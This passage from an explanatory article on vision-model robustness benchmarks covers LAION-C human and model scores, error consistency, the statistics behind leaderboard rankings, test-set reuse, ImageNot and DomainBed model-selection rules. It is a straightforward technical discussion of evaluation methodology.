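| Mosaic | Rebuilds the picture from small unrelated pictures of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
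| Glitched | Shifts strips of the picture and its colours sideways | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short vertical strokes | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with small patches of other pictures | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

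The best single model, a very large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average person. Among general-purpose models of 2024, GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. The published figure for the "best human observer", 55.2%, is the average of the highest human scores on each distortion. It combines results from several people, because each student saw only two of the six distortions.

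*LAION-C* describes these results as a paradigm shift, in which models now match or outperform people on unfamiliar images. The models' lead comes almost entirely from the three distortions in the lower half of the table. On the other three, the best model and the best person are within five points. The creators think models do well on the stickers partly by using bits of background visible between them, which would be a shortcut rather than better recognition of the hidden object.

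Mistakes give another view of the difference. The team measured whether people and models fail on the same pictures, using

error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. Two observers who are each right on 60% of the images would agree on 52% by chance (0.6² + 0.4²). If they actually agree on 70%, their error consistency is 0.18 ÷ 0.48, or 0.375. The values for people and models were at most about 0.45, similar to those for older networks, so the newer models have become more accurate without making more human-like mistakes.

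Even artificial distortions may resemble something in a model's training. BEiT-v2, trained only on ImageNet pictures, scored 43.8% on stickers, well ahead of several web-trained CLIP models. But it scored 11.8% on geometric shapes, where guessing would give about 6%. Models of this type learn by filling in hidden patches of a picture, which is a little like seeing past stickers. The creators suggest this could explain high scores on covered images. If so, a distortion that is absent from the training pictures can still favour models trained by hiding parts of those pictures.

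### Models with undisclosed training data

All these studies depend on open data, because researchers need the training images to remove close matches or renditions and then have to retrain the model to measure the effect. They could do this with LAION, YFCC and ImageNet, but not with the 400 million images behind OpenAI's CLIP, which Fang and colleagues describe as proprietary, or the data behind GPT-4o and Gemini.

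The results can still make one explanation of a closed model's score more likely. OpenAI's CLIP and the version trained on LAION-400M have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 63.4% and 62.9%, and both do far better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet-trained models. If one of them needed renditions in its training data to do so, the other probably did too. But this similarity can't be used to estimate how much of a closed model's score comes from training on pictures like those in the test. The closed model may have been trained on more renditions, fewer renditions, or the test images themselves.

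New test sets help only partly. A closed model that fails on LAION-C has a weakness, whatever its training data, but one that succeeds may be robust or may have been trained on similar distortions. The distance of 70 shows that LAION-C differs from LAION, but nobody outside the companies that build closed models can calculate the same figure for their training data. LAION-C has also been public since 2025. Its creators ask that nobody train on it except for analysis, but outsiders cannot check whether developers who keep their training data private comply.

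A developer could answer some of these questions without releasing any images, by running the similarity search and the style classifier on its own training set and publishing the counts. Retraining would be harder, since even the small CLIP models used in the controlled studies take several days to train on one machine. The largest collection of purely natural images in those studies had 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger scales because the loss was stable from 4 million to 57 million images. No one has trained a model on billions of photographs and no drawings, so it is unknown whether such a model would learn to recognise a sketch.

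## What a leaderboard ranking supports

A leaderboard ranks models by their score on one test set. Suppose model B scores 80.8% on a robustness leaderboard and model A scores 80.0%. Someone might cite this result as evidence that B beats A on this benchmark, that B would also beat A on other images, or that the field has become better at recognising objects. Broader claims depend more on evidence from outside the leaderboard.

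### From a score to a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, approach the problem with a method from psychological testing. An intelligence test score is evidence of general ability only under further assumptions, and they treat benchmark scores the same way:

M(F) ∧ A → I

The claim I follows from M(F), the measured scores of a set of models F, together with the assumptions A. Researchers state the claim, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. The argument that ImageNet error rates reflect error rates in image classification generally has three parts.

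| Part of the argument | Conditions | Verdict for ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation: the result holds for new images like ImageNet's | The models are independent of the test images; the images are an independent sample from one distribution; there are enough of them | Well supported, although reuse of the test set remains a concern |
| Extrapolation: it holds on other classification benchmarks | Results are stable across related tasks and images; different scoring rules give consistent results | Weak for scores, better supported for rankings |
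| Conceptualisation: it holds for image classification as such | The task, the classes and the scoring rule represent the real task | Plausible within limits; single labels and top-5 scoring are weak points |

Freiesleben and Zezulka trust rankings more than scores because a ranking stays the same when a change lowers all models' scores by similar amounts. Their main examples include ImageNetV2, where scores fell but the order hardly changed, and LAIONet, a version of ImageNet rebuilt from LAION. Shirali and Hardt's *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* reports that ImageNet-trained models do much worse on LAIONet. The paper explains that people who select images by looking at them favour simple, stereotyped views of a class, and that selecting by caption alone avoids some of this bias.

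The evidence for stable rankings is somewhat mixed. Freiesleben and Zezulka say an earlier study found that 16 ImageNet models kept nearly the same order on other datasets. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) describes the same study more cautiously, noting that the order was not fully preserved on some smaller and older datasets. *LOVM* (2023), which tries to predict the best vision-language model for a given dataset, found that ranking models by ImageNet accuracy missed changes in their order between datasets. Relabelling also changes the order on some groups of images. Rankings seem most stable among models that had the same training data and differ widely in accuracy.

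A stable ranking also does not show how large an improvement is or which model to use. For choosing a model, Freiesleben and Zezulka add conditions about the decision itself, including whether it reflects the consequences of mistakes and is fair to different groups of people.

### How large a difference has to be

Even the claim that B beats A on this benchmark requires a difference larger than sampling error. Suppose a test set has 7,500 images, the size of ImageNet-A, and a model's accuracy is 80%. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary between random samples of images, is

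√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 7,500) = 0.46 percentage points

If each model is tested on its own sample of 7,500 images, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 × 0.46, or 0.65 points. The difference has to exceed 1.96 × 0.65, or about 1.3 points, to be distinguishable from zero at the 95% level, and B's lead is only 0.8 points.

On a leaderboard, however, both models usually classify the same images. A sample with many blurry pictures lowers both scores, so much of the luck cancels out. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. If a is the share of images that only A gets right and b is the share that only B gets right, then

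difference = b − a

standard error ≈ √((a + b) ÷ n)

The second formula holds when the difference is small. Suppose A alone is right on 270 images and B alone is right on 330. B leads by 60 images, or 0.8 points, and the standard error is √600, or about 24.5 images. The lead is nearly two and a half times the standard error, so this comparison does distinguish the models.

| Images that exactly one model gets right | Smallest distinguishable difference |
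|---|---|
| 32% | 1.28 points |
| 16% | 0.91 points |
| 8% | 0.64 points |
| 4% | 0.45 points |

If two models each had 80% accuracy and made independent mistakes, exactly one of them would be right on 32% of the images (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and comparing them on the same images would be no more sensitive than comparing them on separate samples. Mania and Sra found that real ImageNet models make much more similar mistakes, so comparing them image by image can detect smaller differences. This comparison requires each model's answer to every image, which a leaderboard that gives only overall accuracies does not provide.

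Long leaderboards create many chances for false differences. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so if all twenty were equally good, nine or ten pairs would appear different at the 95% level. The top place can be especially uncertain. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a contest in which 160 models predicted how teenagers' lives had turned out. When researchers resampled the test data, the top model for predicting school grades changed more than half the time.

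Comparing models image by image can also show that a change in ranking is mostly noise. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) ranks 16 image-text models by two related measures. The order differs between the two rankings for 31 of the 120 pairs of models, but only two of those pairs have a clear difference between the models on both measures.

These calculations treat the trained models as fixed. A claim that one training method beats another also has to account for variation between training runs. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained eight kinds of network on CIFAR-10 many times, redrawing the data and the training settings each time. For each kind, accuracy had a standard deviation of between 0.21 and 0.29 points, so a lead of a few tenths of a point, based on one run per method, is weak evidence that the leading method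 is better.

### Tuning to a reused test set

Estimates of sampling error are valid only if nobody used the test images to develop the models. Adaptive overfitting occurs when researchers repeatedly adjust their models in response to test scores and end up with choices that suit those images better than new ones.

Someone who can submit repeatedly to the same test can raise their leaderboard score by random guessing alone. Suppose a test has 10,000 images and two equally likely classes, and someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses and keeps the roughly 500 that score above 50%. Each of these is right on about 50.4% of the images, by luck. A majority vote among them combines these small advantages and scores about 57% on the test, but it would still score about 50% on new images.

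The theoretical error in test scores grows quickly as researchers reuse a test set. For k models fixed before anyone sees a score on n test images, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives a largest likely error of about √(log k ÷ n), ignoring constant factors. For models that researchers adapt to earlier scores, *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) gives a worst case of about √(k ÷ n). With 1,000 models and 50,000 images, these formulas give 1.2 and 14 percentage points, respectively.

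*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, as clear evidence of overfitting to a test set. Competitors there see their scores on one test set during the contest, and the organisers decide the winner on another. But a later study of a hundred Kaggle competitions, described in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), compared the two sets of scores and found little sign of substantial overfitting. ImageNetV2 had suggested the same for ImageNet.

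Several things may keep real research far from the worst case. One is a large number of classes, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues. With 1,000 classes, a random guess is rarely right, so it is much harder to learn the test labels from scores. Another is similarity between models, which *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) identifies. If a hundred models give nearly the same answers, testing them all offers far fewer chances to benefit from luck than testing a hundred unrelated ones.

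Fregonara and colleagues measured what happens when researchers openly tune on the test set. Researchers often do this with ImageNet's validation images. PyTorch's official training example, for instance, checks accuracy on them after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. The team trained 36,000 models on five datasets, two related to images and three to language. For each network, they tried 30 random combinations of settings and chose the best combination twice, once by accuracy on separate validation data and once by test accuracy.

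On CIFAR-10, choosing by test accuracy raised the score by only 0.08 to 0.18 points. On the language tasks, the average gain was usually between half a point and two points. When all models had this advantage, only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places across the five datasets, and both pairs were too close to tell apart. When only one model at a time had it, 18 of 40 overtook a rival. A leaderboard that mixes entries with and without this advantage can therefore rank models wrongly.

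The experiment probably understates what years of development could do. Each random combination was independent of earlier results, whereas researchers build on whatever scored well. The CIFAR-10 networks were also too far apart in accuracy to swap ranks easily.

Researchers may also tune their methods to the particular kinds of shift in a robustness benchmark, as the smaller gains on ImageNet-C-bar suggest. Testing on fresh images with the same kinds of shift would not expose this.

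### A dataset unlike ImageNet

Salaudeen and Hardt asked whether researchers would have reached the same ranking of network designs if they had spent the 2010s on a very different dataset. They built ImageNot, which matches ImageNet's scale but shares few of its other features. They chose 1,000 WordNet nouns that are not ImageNet classes and took 1,000 pictures for each from LAION-5B, a web collection of over five billion captioned images. To select the pictures, they used a text-only language model to match captions to the classes' dictionary definitions. Nobody checked the labels, which are much noisier than ImageNet's. A network trained to identify which of the two datasets a picture came from was right 97% of the time.

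Nine network designs, from AlexNet to recent transformers and convolutional networks, ranked in the same order when trained from scratch on ImageNot as they did on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% for AlexNet to about 60% for the best network, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, so the best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. When each network's accuracy was divided by AlexNet's on the same dataset, the ratios on ImageNot plotted against those on ImageNet fell close to a line with a slope of 1.01.

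Salaudeen and Hardt knew which ranking to expect and could have kept tuning the networks until they got it. To prevent this, they gave every network design the same tuning budget and widened the range of settings only if some networks failed to train.

The result is strong evidence that the large advances of the ImageNet years did not depend on ImageNet's particular classes or careful labels. It is weaker evidence about small differences between designs. The nine designs span 28 points of ImageNet accuracy, so their order is fairly easy to preserve, and when the team trained each one from scratch on CIFAR-10 three times, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped. The team also chose designs that were already influential and widely available, and a design that worked only on ImageNet would have been less likely to become either.

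ImageNot offers only a small test of robustness. Salaudeen and Hardt tested models on the original images and on 16 altered versions, including blurred, cropped, rotated and recoloured ones. Average accuracy again improved in much the same way on ImageNot and ImageNet. ConvNeXt overtook EfficientNet on both, and MobileNet did slightly better than expected on ImageNot.

This result does not establish that robustness rankings carry over. All the alterations are simple and synthetic, and the average reflects general accuracy as well as robustness. If shifted accuracy follows standard accuracy, a stable order on one will usually produce a stable order on the other, even if none of the designs has effective robustness. The study also compared network designs, whereas robustness researchers often compare training methods for the same network. The gains from changing the training method are smaller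 and, on corrupted images at least, depend heavily on the choice of test.

### DomainBed and the rule for choosing a model

Domain generalisation methods provide a more direct test of robustness rankings. They train on images from several "domains", such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and are meant to work on one absent from training, such as sketches. By 2020 there were dozens of these methods, but researchers had tested them with different networks, datasets and amounts of tuning.

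*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight specialised methods with plain training, which minimises the average error over all the training images. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven datasets. The researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings per method for each hidden domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the best specialised method averaged 67.2%. The published version extends the comparison to 14 methods.

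Plain training also beat the best earlier results on four datasets. On PACS, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best published method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. A later benchmark paper, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), says DomainBed revealed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent test procedures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were more cautious, writing that their result did not refute earlier work, because some competing methods might also improve with the same techniques.

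A researcher who trains 20 versions of a model has to choose which one to enter. Normally they would pick the version that does best on validation images similar to the test images, but in domain generalization the test domain is supposed to be unknown. DomainBed compares three rules for choosing. The first is to pick the version that does best on held-out images from the training domains. The second is to leave out each training domain in turn, test how well the same settings work on it, and retrain with the best settings. The third is to pick the version that does best on images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include this last rule for comparison but do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

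| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen by hiding a training domain | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

IRM, which looks for features that support the same best classifier in every domain, ranks eighth of the nine methods when models are chosen on the training domains and second when they are chosen on the test domain. Most of this difference comes from Colored MNIST, a digit dataset in which colour is misleading at test time. Using colour improves accuracy on images from the training domains, so choosing models on those images tends to reject the ones that ignore it. IRM scores 51.8% on Colored MNIST when chosen on the training domains and 70.2% when chosen on the test domain, while plain training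 goes from 52.0% to 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averages nearly two points below plain training even when chosen on the test domain.

A score measures a method together with its rule for choosing the final model, so if a benchmark leaves the rule open, differences in score may come from the rule as well as the method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call a method without such a rule incomplete. The contrast with Colored MNIST also limits what DomainBed can show about methods for removing shortcuts. If most of DomainBed's datasets are misspecified for testing shortcut removal, plain training could match the specialised methods on them even if some of those methods work as intended.

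### Pretrained weights

For photographs and drawings, DomainBed started every method from the same network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's labels. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that this pretraining already teaches the network much of what the test is supposed to measure. To check, they trained only the last layer and froze the rest, so the model could learn little from the training domains.

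On OfficeHome, which contains images of everyday objects in four styles, the frozen network scored 67.9% and a fully retrained one scored 65.5%. On PACS, the frozen network matched full retraining on photographs (97.7% against 97.4%) but fell far behind on sketches (45.9% against 77.1%). We would expect this pattern if the frozen network's accuracy came from ImageNet training that had covered similar images. Full retraining can also damage good features, which may explain some of the frozen network's success.

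Yu and colleagues recommend starting from networks trained on images without labels, or from scratch, and testing each model on several unseen domains. With a ResNet-50 trained without labels, the order of ten methods changed noticeably. RSC rose from seventh to second, going from 0.6 points below plain training to 2.2 above. Fishr fell from third to eighth on a smaller change, from 0.6 points above plain training to 0.3 below. SWAD, which looks for solutions that still work when the network's weights change slightly, came first with every starting network and beat plain training by two to three points. The 2020 finding that nothing clearly beats plain training is therefore out of date.

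ImageNet weights belong in a test of which system works best, because people building a classifier would want to use them. But they are a problem when researchers credit a gain to what a method learned from the training domains.

### The leaderboard today

DomainBed is now used mainly as a shared test procedure. A copy of its project page on Ecosyste.ms, last updated in October 2024, still lists results from October 2020 as current, although contributors added methods until 2024. Papers with Code, which hosted about 1,500 machine learning leaderboards, shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*.

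Researchers now mostly publish their own comparison tables, which are hard to combine. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% on PACS for plain training and 87.3% for the best method. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports only 62.2% for plain training on the same dataset because it freezes the pretrained network to isolate each method's effect. Many papers also still start from the pretrained network that Yu and colleagues criticised. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), for example, uses the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and chooses models on the training domains.

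The highest scores come from methods that start with a different kind of network. The top method in HyperAI's table *Domain Generalization On Domainnet* is built on CLIP and scores 65.5%, compared with 41.2% for plain training in 2020. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that leakage between training and test data often compromises such tests of CLIP. The 24-point difference reflects the new method, a stronger network and CLIP's earlier exposure to paintings, sketches and clip art, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.
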